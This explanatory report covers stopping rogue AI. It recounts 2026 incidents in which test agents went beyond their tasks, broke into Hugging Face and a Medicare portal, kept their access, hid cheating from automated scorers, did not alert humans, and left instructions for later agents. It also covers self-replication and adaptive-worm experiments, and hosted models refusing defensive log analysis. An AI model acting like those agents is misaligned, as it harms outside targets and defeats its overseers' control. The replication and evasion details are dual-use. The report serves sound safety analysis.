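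Neither Hutchins nor Freund needed permission, because anyone could buy the domain, and Freund had the suspect software on his own computer and public source code to compare it against. If the attackers had already owned the domain, Hutchins would have had to persuade a registry to take it from them. That could have been slow, as it was with Conficker, when some registries wanted court orders. Freund could still have measured the half-second delay if xz had been a company's secret code, but he might have had to leave the explanation to the company. Outsiders are in a similar position with an AI model that runs on its developer's servers.

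The third advantage came mostly from the adversary. Kryptos Logic observed that WannaCry's creators all but abandoned it. If they had released a copy without the domain check that same evening, Hutchins would have given people a few more hours to install the patch, which would have been useful, but he would not have stopped the attack. In the xz case, speed mattered more before the discovery than after it, because the attacker could hardly keep working in the project once everyone was looking. Conficker's creator released a modified version four days after the defenders publicly announced the Working Group, and an AI worm that rewrote its own code might need far less time.

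Without help, Hutchins's domain would have gone offline and Freund would have protected only himself, but neither needed everyone to help. Each distributor that removed the backdoor protected its own users, whatever the others did, and Hutchins's domain protected even organisations that never installed the patch. These were mostly aggregate efforts, so a few laggards could not undo the rest of the work. The Conficker defenders needed every registry to cooperate, because a single one that refused could give the worm's author a way to reach infected computers.

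### The attempts nobody hears about

People remember Hutchins and Freund because they succeeded. Hutchins registered several thousand domains in a year, and one made him famous. A researcher who registers a domain and achieves nothing has no reason to write about it, and nobody can list the slow logins that other developers ignored.

The fight against Srizbi, a spam botnet, is one recorded failure. Srizbi lost its main control servers in November 2008, and its machines began trying backup domains generated by a formula. The security company FireEye worked out the formula and, with some help from others, registered the names first. It had bought a couple of hundred, according to IDM's *Botnet Rises from the Ashes*, when it decided that it could not afford to continue. The criminals then registered names of their own, and The Register (2008) reported that some 100,000 infected machines could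 connect to the new control servers for about 13 hours. FireEye had the skill, the access and the right idea, which the Conficker defenders later borrowed, but it had only enough money to keep going for a few weeks.

WannaCry and xz show that one person can sometimes be enough to stop an attack, but they are almost no evidence of how often that happens. If a thousand people each had a 1% chance of stopping an attack alone, about ten would succeed, and a history based only on the accounts of those ten would make lone defenders look very reliable.

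The record leaves out some successes too. If Freund had found the malicious code before its first release, it might have been known only as an obscure bug report. Security companies also block many attacks before they grow big enough to get a name. There seems to be no good count of these quiet successes or of the quiet failures, so it is hard to tell which way the famous cases mislead.

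## Who noticed and stopped the AI agents that exceeded their limits in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents acted against outside organisations without anybody telling them to. Three incidents are well documented: an intrusion at Hugging Face, a test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and a breach of an Australian government health portal. In each case, the agents' operator could in principle have switched them off, but had difficulty noticing that it should.

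### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, some of the agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts their first recorded action at 02:28 UTC on Thursday 9 July. The last was at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut off network access. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions, 44% of them from Saturday.

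Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they counted roughly 1,200 agents that had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Hugging Face caught the intrusion with the help of AI. It uses a language model to separate real threats from routine security alerts, and a combination of several alerts revealed the break-in, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company could have caught it sooner, because several security tools had picked up signs of the attack while it was under way, but nobody had connected them or given them high enough priority. The busiest day also fell on a weekend, which probably made the attack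 harder to catch. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face closed the flaws that the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement, all without knowing whose agents they were. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it supposed that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without any. Both guesses were wrong, because the agents ran on OpenAI's own models, mainly an unreleased one. The defence still worked, in that the agents had got into five datasets but Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public.

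It is unclear how much the defenders did to end the attack. Many of the agents' runs, including those of all the main coordinators Wijk and colleagues identified, had ended by the morning of 12 July, and activity then fell sharply. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators think some outside process ended the runs. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so this was probably luck. But the agents still took more than 1,100 actions on 13 July, so cutting off their access mattered.

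### Why hosted models refused to help

Hugging Face needed to find out what the agents had done, but the logs were too long for people to read. At a minute per action, one person would have needed more than seven working weeks to review the 17,600 actions. The company gave the logs to its own AI agents, which built a timeline, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys in hours instead of days.

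It first tried hosted models, which run on their developers' servers. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and reported that they refused much of the work. To investigate an attack, a defender has to show the model real attack commands and code. An attacker seeking help would submit much the same material, and the safeguards could not distinguish the two.

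Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released in mid-June (Fortune, 2026). Because Hugging Face ran the model on its own computers, no other company's safeguards could block the work, and it did not have to send the stolen credentials in the logs to another company. The same openness that makes a dangerous open-weight model so hard to stop let Hugging Face use this one for defense without anyone's permission.

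Hugging Face advises other organisations to have such a model tested and ready before they are attacked, but says it is not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. This seems right, because a model that helped everyone who claimed to be a defender would also help many attackers. Developers can make exceptions for people they have checked in advance. AISI, for example, is allowed to switch off some safeguards for its tests. Hugging Face apparently had no such arrangement when it needed one.

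### How OpenAI found out

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face a week after it ended. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that the FBI had heard about the intrusion before OpenAI noticed it, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

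On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity in its research systems, which had not yet been connected to Hugging Face. The next day, according to OpenAI's later technical report, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and warned the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after a break-in at its own systems, and that its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. The companies needed both sets of evidence to show that they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI publicly admitted its role on 21 July.

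Hugging Face's defence had not stopped the agents inside OpenAI. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems. Only OpenAI could stop them. It stopped the tests on 20 July and had shut down all known work with that family of models by 23 July. It then found another version still in light use, which it shut down on 29 July. Finding and stopping everything took OpenAI nine days, even though it had full control of the machines.

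OpenAI had missed at least three earlier chances to stop the agents. In May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity and responders traced it to a hacking test, but the on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). On 5 July, responders took an internal service offline after discovering that agents had taken control of it. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

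The on-call staff in June had the skill to trace the activity and the means to stop it, but they misjudged whether it was a bug or a crisis. This was hard to judge because a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and found no agent that alerted a human, though between three and six considered it. They relied on AI to read most of the transcripts, so they may have missed some cases, but the results give little reason to rely on agents to report one another.

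### The AI Security Institute's test

AISI reacted much faster than OpenAI once it had an alert, though AISI's agents had been misbehaving for about three days by then. It had run a hacking challenge 122 times, using seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents went beyond the test and took 19 actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI had given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped from anything, and it had switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. It did both to measure the most that the models could do.

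On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the test began checking within minutes, and within an hour of the alert had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI did not have to ask anyone's permission or work out whose agents they were. But it had been relying on general security monitoring, and nobody was watching the test as it ran. If the agent had not used Tor, it might have carried on for much longer.

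Meanwhile, the agents' targets had to protect themselves. The maintainer refused the malicious code, and another member of the public suspected it was malicious and opened it only in a sealed-off environment. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

GitHub, which hosts the software project, then helped AISI remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. The removal mattered because one agent had left accounts and instructions for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents had found and used them.

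### The Medicare portal

Nobody stopped an OpenAI agent that broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 19 June, Australian time. The agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal test, and it retrieved files that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) summarises documents tabled in the Australian parliament. They show that OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September.

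The news reached the prime minister's office about 92 days after the breach. OpenAI took roughly 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it by email. The government took the remaining nine days to pass the news on.

OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, but Hugging Face published its own warning within three days of cutting off the agents, before it knew who was responsible. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the delay. He also said investigators would ask why the government's systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). In September, the government was still unsure whether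 the agent had affected three other public bodies, TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports.

### What defenders could do without the operator

| Incident | Who noticed | Who stopped it | How long it took | Whose help was needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face; OpenAI noticed separate activity in its own systems | Hugging Face cut off access; OpenAI halted the source | 4.5 days to cut off access; 11 days until OpenAI began shutting the agents down | Each company needed the other's evidence to trace the agents |
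| AISI | AISI's security team; people the agents targeted | AISI | About three days, but within an hour of the alert | GitHub helped with the clean-up |
| Medicare | OpenAI, in a later review | Nobody, as far as is known | About 54 days to find it and 83 to report it | The government needed OpenAI to tell it |

Hugging Face and the software maintainer could protect themselves without knowing where the agents came from. But each protected only what they controlled, and the agents could still try elsewhere. OpenAI's agents had used four accounts at other online services.

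Stopping an AI agent at its source protects every target at once. This is a best-effort good, but only the operator or someone with power over the operator can supply it. Even a highly skilled engineer at Hugging Face could not have switched off a computer at OpenAI. The victims therefore depended on the operator to notice the problem, admit it and act.

In July, that cooperation was fairly easy. The two companies already had a business relationship, and they connected their investigations within about a day of OpenAI's alert. The security researcher Bruce Schneier expects that there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company (Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). A Chinese company might have answered just as promptly. But even between Australia and the United States, which are close allies, the Medicare warning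 took 83 days to arrive.

### Rogue AI or bad practice

Some critics object to describing these events as AI going rogue. The data scientist Rumman Chowdhury supports effective ways to shut AI down, but thinks that talk of a "big off switch" distracts from a deeper fault in the industry, which is that companies give their agents more tools and login details than the job requires. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil said, "I refuse to believe that AI did this. OpenAI did this." Zee News, which quotes them both, adds that an off switch helps only after somebody has noticed the problem.

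According to the AI Now Institute, where she works, former OpenAI safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf says that basic engineering practices could have prevented the July incident and that talk of the models' autonomy lets the company escape responsibility. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, similarly argues in Governance Intelligence that people decided to switch off the safeguards and the system followed the instructions in its prompt.

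OpenAI had alerts, an off switch and people on call, and it restarted the tests days after finding that agents had taken over one of its services. AISI says it failed to revisit its internet access policy quickly enough as models improved. Australia has set up a taskforce that will consider whether the Medicare breach was a crime. Schneier asks why the US government has not charged OpenAI under US computer crime law, and compares the July incident to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that also got loose. A single state can prosecute a company without a treaty, at least when the company is within its reach.

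Cools's claim that the agents followed instructions is harder to accept. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognised in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and nearly all of them went ahead, though one declined to take part. In AISI's test, some faulty instructions led agents to believe that they could not complete the task without going out of bounds, but agents also misbehaved when the instructions were correct. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

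If the critics are right that ordinary good practice would have been enough, each company can prevent such incidents in its own tests. But preventing the next one requires every company that tests powerful agents to do so, because a lapse at any of them could cause it.

### How far these cases can be generalised

All three incidents involved tests, often with safeguards switched off, and the operators still controlled the computers the agents ran on. Similar behaviour also occurs outside tests. According to Eurasia Review, Anthropic reported on 9 October that its Claude models had taken unintended actions, several during regular use, though it said the effects were minimal.

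None of the agents set out to survive a shutdown by spreading around the world. OpenAI's agents tried to keep their access to the machines they had broken into, but their goal was a better score on a test. They worked hard to hide their cheating from the automated scorer and rarely seemed to think about hiding from people. OpenAI still took a week to find them, and agents that wanted to stay hidden from people would presumably have been harder to find.

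The public record contains only incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed. The Medicare breach might have gone unnoticed if OpenAI had not reviewed its old runs. Earlier in the year, a group of its agents had taken over a German wiki. Employees told Reuters they had known about the takeover for weeks, and OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters published the story, according to Nolan (2026).

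## Cyber capability: AI that copies itself, and the contest between attack and defence

The agents in the 2026 incidents ran on computers that their operators controlled, so the operators could switch the agents off once they knew about the problem. They would lose that option if an AI broke into other people's computers and ran copies of itself there. How likely this is depends on how well AI can hack, which means finding a flaw in a computer system and using it to gain control. Defenders trying to shut down the copies would need the same skill, as well as permission to act on other people's machines.

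### Copying itself onto another machine

To spread over a network, an AI has to break into a machine, copy its weights and supporting software there, and get the copy running. Researchers first tested the copying without the break-in. A team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) that agents running on two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, could copy themselves. A follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), reported that 11 of 32 systems could do so.

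Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues were more cautious in 2025. They split self-replication into 86 smaller tasks and found that five leading models could do many of them but did not yet pose a credible threat.

The Fudan agents had direct access to the target machine, so the tests did not show that a model could gain access by itself. The AI safety group Palisade Research added that step in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), telling agents to break into a server and set up a working AI model on it.

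| Model | Released | Runs without a refusal | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 85 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 36 | 12 (33%) |

The percentages leave out runs in which the model refused the task, as GPT-5.4 did in 46 of 82. The models installed one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models rather than copies of themselves, because their own weights stay on their developers' servers. Better hacking explains little of the rise from 6% to 81%, since even Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 runs. It usually failed to transfer the Qwen model or get it working.

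Open-weight models can copy their own weights. Qwen3.6-27B did so in 16 of 48 runs, using a single data-centre chip. In a separate demonstration, it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. The researchers then stopped it. A larger Qwen model was less reliable over several steps, succeeding in 19% of attempts at the first copy, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. With only one try at each step, it would reach a third copy about once in a thousand attempts, but outside a test a model could retry the steps that failed.

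The targets were easy to break into. Each had one simple flaw, no defences, and login details stored where an intruder could find them. The agents knew which machine to attack, and that machine had chips powerful enough to run a copy. Air and colleagues think finding such servers would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compares the test environments to "soft jelly" and expects much less alarming results at a company with even moderate monitoring. Palisade's Jeffrey Ladish thinks the world is rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. The experiment doesn't show how close that point is, because the rapid improvement was in copying, and breaking into a well-defended company is a different problem.

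AI may not always need powerful servers to copy itself. In October 2026, Anthropic published a study of whether AI could spread through cheap, often poorly secured internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (roughly, weights) struggled to complete all the steps. GLM-5.2, the model that Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in, completed them, but in simplified tests that omitted some security steps. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* adds that 15 cheap television boxes together ran a relatively large model, though slowly. A model with 9 billion parameters ran on eight of the nine types of hardware that Anthropic tried, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns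 small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*.

Anthropic said that no fully autonomous replicator existed yet, but that small models could have the necessary ability by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. This extrapolation could easily be wrong by a year. There is less doubt that vulnerable devices are plentiful. Cybernews mentions Kimwolf, a botnet that included more than 1.8 million Android devices.

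An agent might also spread without copying any weights. *personality self replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that a set of small text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, defines an agent such as OpenClaw. The larger Qwen model's weights take up about 119 gigabytes, more than two million times as much. But the text files still need a model to run on. If a company hosts that model, it can stop the agent by cutting off access, which it couldn't do to an agent running on its own copy of the weights.

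These experiments mostly measure whether AI can replicate when somebody tells it to, and a criminal can give an AI the same instruction that Palisade did. Air and colleagues note that the AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests, even as models' measured ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. But other researchers found that over half the models they tested would try to replicate under certain pressures.

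### A worm that changes its method

A Toronto-led team supervised by Papernot has now built, in a laboratory, the AI-driven worm he described as so hard to stop. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team released it on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one chip. It had no advance information about the machines' flaws, so it examined each machine and worked out an attack to suit it.

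In 15 runs of seven days each, the worm on average took full control of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines (70%) and launched working copies on 20.4 (62%). Guan and colleagues also say that it exploited 73.8% of the network, but that figure matches 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 flaws that the worm correctly identified.

The worm took about five days to reach half the network, which is very slow for a worm. The conditions were also favourable. Every machine had at least one planted flaw and could reach every other machine, and there was no security software to block the worm. In the main runs, the copies did their reasoning on a shared pool of chips, so spreading without one might take even longer. In a separate test, the worm managed to set up its own model on a captured machine in about 69% of 32 attempts.

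Only 44% of attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, and most failures came from mistakes in the code the model wrote. But the copies could try again, and if attempts were independent, five would give about a 94% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.56^5). They were not really independent, since some machines were much harder to take over than others, and about ten machines usually remained uncompromised for the whole week.

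A conventional worm carries a fixed set of methods, so a defender who finds the right weak point can stop it entirely. Suppose a network has ten kinds of flaw, each on a random 10% of machines. A worm that can use only one kind can infect 10% of the machines, and patching that flaw everywhere stops it. A worm that can use all ten can infect about 65% (1 − 0.9^10), and patching one flaw everywhere lowers that only to about 61% (1 − 0.9^9).

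A self-copying AI may also have no equivalent of WannaCry's kill-switch domain. The Toronto worm had no central server for a defender to take over. Copies on weak machines relied on copies that had captured better chips, and could switch to another if one of those went offline. Surviving copies could also reinfect a machine after someone had cleaned it. The worm rewrote its own code a few times to get past security controls, so the researchers kept containment measures outside any machine it could capture.

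Publishing a patch may even help such a worm, because the notice describes a flaw that it can exploit on machines that haven't been patched. Guan and colleagues included flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. Using public information about them, the worm succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts. Patching can also be slow, and many organisations were still vulnerable to WannaCry two months after Microsoft released its patch.

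Defenders can instead focus on what all the copies have in common. The Toronto worm needed powerful chips and queried its model hundreds of times for each target. It also left obvious traces, because the researchers had chosen not to make it stealthy. Dividing a network into sections would leave each copy with fewer machines to attack. None of this requires knowing which flaw the worm will use next. But each organisation has to do it on its own network, preferably before the worm arrives, so a brilliant engineer at one company can't do it for the rest.

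### What favours attackers and what favours defenders

The offence-defence balance is the resources needed to attack successfully compared with those needed to prevent the attack. The idea comes from the study of war, where, as a rule of thumb, an invader needs three times as many troops as the defender. In computing, many people believe that attackers have the advantage. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments for each side and considered how AI might affect them. Lohn found no single answer, since AI will strengthen some of the arguments and weaken others.

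Speed currently seems to favour attackers. In Palisade's tests, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, while the median organisation takes 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 figure that Air and colleagues cite. Defenders can slow an intruder down, for example by holding large file transfers until a person approves them. Lohn points out that attackers already exploit new flaws quickly while defenders are often slow to install fixes, so defenders may have more to gain from AI.

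Attacks are becoming very cheap. The Toronto worm ran on stolen computing power, so each new infection would cost the worm's owner nothing. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) warns that attackers will target niche and custom-built systems that used to be too much work to attack. Checking for attacks can be expensive. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites research on attackers who hide new flaws in patches they offer to software projects, much as the AI Security Institute's agent tried to do. Defending against this costs about a thousand times as much as attempting it, and automated checks catch only around 62% of cases. But defenders can share the cost, because once one of them has identified an attack, security companies can send all their customers the means of recognising it.

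Attackers can keep trying after they fail, but defenders have to be careful because a bad update can crash a hospital's computers. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights. Defenders therefore test patches and seek approval before installing them, which leaves the flaws open in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues add that AI tools are hard to adopt in critical sectors because they lack standard quality checks, which does not hold attackers back. Faster patching would not be enough by itself. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models a system's flaws as a queue, in which defenders have to discover each flaw before they can patch it. In one scenario they patch quickly enough but still fall behind, because the number of attackers grows faster than defenders' ability to discover flaws.

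The defenders' main advantage is that they own their systems. They can legally watch everything on their networks, change the layout and unplug machines. They can also run the best AI they can afford, on large computers with full access to the data. An intruder has to use the victim's hardware or send data out, and either may reveal the intrusion. Owning the systems helps less against attackers who look for flaws in open-source software, since they can do that on their own computers.

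The defender's advantage also ends at the edge of its own network. Lohn notes that companies have very little legal freedom to use offensive techniques, even in self-defence. If an AI copies itself from a company's server to a stranger's, the company may have no right to follow it, even with the skill to do so. This is a serious problem for proposals to send "hunter-killer" AI after a rogue system.

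Direct contests between AI attackers and AI defenders have given mixed results. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites 23 of them, in which the defending agents patched 54.3% of the flaws and the attacking agents got initial access in 28.3% of cases. But the difference was no longer statistically significant when the defenders also had to keep services running and prevent every intrusion. *Certifying Ghosts* interprets this as an equilibrium, which is possible, but failing to find a difference in 23 contests is weak evidence that the two sides are equal.

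### Attack and defence in 2026

The most encouraging evidence for defenders comes from Project Glasswing. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large American companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software flaws with little human help. In a test by the AI Security Institute, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, though nobody was defending the network. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared companies that had access with Chinese and Russian companies that didn't. Those with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

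The extra disclosures do not seem to have helped attackers. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch. But the number exploited did not change, so there is no clear sign that attackers were less successful overall. Mosk also could not observe whether users installed the patches.

Glasswing helped only some defenders, because Anthropic does not allow companies from China or Russia to use its models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) compares a country without frontier AI to an underfunded organisation with old computers. Both face attackers strengthened by AI and lack an equivalent defence.

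Many attackers do not need a model as good as Mythos. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers used software designed for testing an organisation's own security, and they broke into some systems and disrupted services. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, they exploited basic weaknesses that had built up over years, such as easily guessed passwords. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* says the change was in the speed and persistence of the attacks, at low cost.

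Earlier that month, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had made a similar point in ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, blaming flaws that organisations "tolerated for far too long" rather than new kinds of attack. This means that ordinary precautions still work, but that many organisations have not taken them. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports the centre's warning that poorly secured organisations are falling further behind those that defend themselves with AI.

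A discovery that December was much harder to deal with. In a joint announcement, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that each had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. Both companies were testing unreleased models at the time. Weaknesses of this kind are as old as the methods themselves. The companies told the US government and are keeping their methods secret. They say that the public faces no immediate threat and that the weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers.

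In this case defenders apparently found the weaknesses before attackers did, and replacement cryptography already existed. But two companies found weaknesses separately within months, so others probably can too. One successful effort was enough to find a weakness, but the repair requires every organisation that uses the affected cryptography to replace it. OpenAI and Anthropic had expected their own switch to take several more years, and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

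### Whether good AI will stop bad AI

Some technologists expect well-behaved AI to stop badly behaved AI. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Bengio, has argued that society will use better AI systems against harmful ones, much as it uses the police against criminals. The investor Marc Andreessen has similarly argued for using AI to defend against people who misuse it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is less confident that defence will win by itself. He proposes "defensive acceleration", or developing protective technologies faster than those that help attackers.

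For the argument to work, five things have to be true:

1. Enough AI systems are working to stop the rogue one.
2. Those systems are at least as capable as the rogue.
3. Equal capability is enough to win.
4. The defending systems are in place wherever an attack could do serious harm.
5. They do what their owners want.

Most AI works for ordinary companies and users who would want a rogue AI stopped, so defenders probably outnumber attackers. But an AI agent does not police other AIs unless somebody gives it that job. Hugging Face's security AI helped catch the July intrusion. Investigators also searched the transcripts of some OpenAI agents and found that none had alerted a human to what the others were doing.

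The defenders' AI may well be better than a criminal's. Mythos Preview, which was available only for defence, scored 57.2 on a US government test of exploiting flaws, while the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored about 40. But attackers can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, while Hugging Face found that the hosted models it wanted to use for defence refused to help. The police comparison does not hold at all if the rogue AI is the most capable model in existence. OpenAI's agents in July were running mainly on a model that nobody outside the company had.

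Lohn uses a thought experiment to show why a defender with better AI might still lose. Suppose the defender finds and fixes a million flaws, and a much weaker attacker finds only a thousand. The attacker can get in if even one of those thousand is missing from the defender's million. If each flaw the attacker finds has a 99.9% chance of being on the defender's list, the chance that all thousand are on it is only about 37% (0.999^1000), so the attacker gets in about 63% of the time.

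The attack fails if the stronger AI finds every flaw that the weaker one does. Good defences also have several layers. If the attacker had to get through three, each with the same independent 63% chance, the attack would succeed only about 25% of the time. Lohn also considers the possibility that defenders may eventually find most flaws, or replace vulnerable software with programs they can prove secure. This seems to me the best reply on behalf of LeCun and Andreessen, but it doesn't address the period before defenders get that far.

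Getting the defences in place is the most doubtful part. The NCSC's reports describe organisations that have not dealt with weak passwords, let alone installed defensive AI. Supporters can answer that AI will make good security cheap enough for everyone, and Lohn agrees that widely available expert AI would help small organisations most. The British government is funding one attempt, a five-year programme for a national system of automated defence called Cyber Shield, but the attacks are already under way.

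Defensive AI can also go wrong. Attackers may be able to deceive it, and an error in a widely used system would affect all its users at once. In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout supports the plan but warns that in critical environments "the wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as the attack itself". Requiring human approval reduces that risk but loses some of the speed that made AI attractive.

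The argument is fairly convincing for a well-funded company under attack from a criminal with an open-weight model. It is much less convincing for a neglected hospital network, or for any defender facing a rogue frontier model. Buterin's version is stronger than LeCun's because he treats the defenders' advantage as something people have to create. Glasswing is roughly what he has in mind, though the model it uses could have done great damage in other hands. Stopping most attacks is also not enough if a single successful one could be catastrophic.

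### What one skilled person still adds

Few people can still beat the best AI on technical skill alone. Guan and colleagues cite a test on a live company network in which an AI system outperformed nine of ten professional security testers. After Hutchins registered WannaCry's domain, he took more than three hours to learn what he had done. A current model could probably have explained the code in minutes to anyone who asked.

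People can still search for flaws in software that AI has not examined. Mosk studied independent researchers who had no access to Mythos and are paid for each flaw they report in companies' software. After Glasswing began, those who had worked only on the participating companies' software stayed in the market. They reported 57% fewer flaws in that software, but about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. This may not last once every company has a model like Mythos, but for now there is plenty of software that nobody has examined properly.

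A person can also make decisions that an organisation is unwilling to leave to a machine. Somebody has to judge whether an odd signal justifies disconnecting a hospital's servers, and Lohn thinks it may be unwise to delegate such high-stakes actions even to reliable AI. But people can get such decisions wrong, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June.

But one person cannot check everything. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* describes AI producing convincing but false reports of flaws in seconds, which experts then spend hours or days reviewing. If a false report takes two hours to rule out, 20 a day would occupy five people full-time, so a lone maintainer would need AI just to decide which reports to read.

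With AI, one defender can do work that used to take a team, as Hugging Face's investigators did in July. Attackers have gained in the same way, so the defender may be no better off. Using AI also does not give the defender the authority to act on somebody else's machines.

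## Technical means of shutdown, from one company's off switch to the whole internet

Shutdown methods with a limited reach, such as one company's off switch, are precise and take little effort, but they work only while the AI stays on machines that someone responsible controls. Methods with a global reach, such as shutting down the whole internet, would harm a great many bystanders and might not work.

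| Means | Who can use it | What it stops | What it leaves running | Cost to bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's off switch | Whoever runs the AI | Copies on the operator's machines | Copies elsewhere | Low for a test, high for a service that hospitals use |
| Government order | A state with power over the operator | A hosted model, for all its users | Downloaded weights and most foreign models | Everyone who depends on the model |
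| Licensed chips | Whoever issues the licences | AI on those chips, once the licence expires | Chips without the feature | Other users of the same chips |
| Internet shutdown | Many network operators in many countries | Much of the copying and communication | Copies already installed | Nearly everyone |
| Hunter-killer AI | Anyone with a capable enough model | Copies it can find and defeat | Hidden or well-defended copies | Owners of the machines it enters |
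| Nuclear electromagnetic pulse | A state with many nuclear weapons | Some electronics and power supplies | Shielded machines and backups | Enormous, with a risk of nuclear war |

### What an operator can switch off

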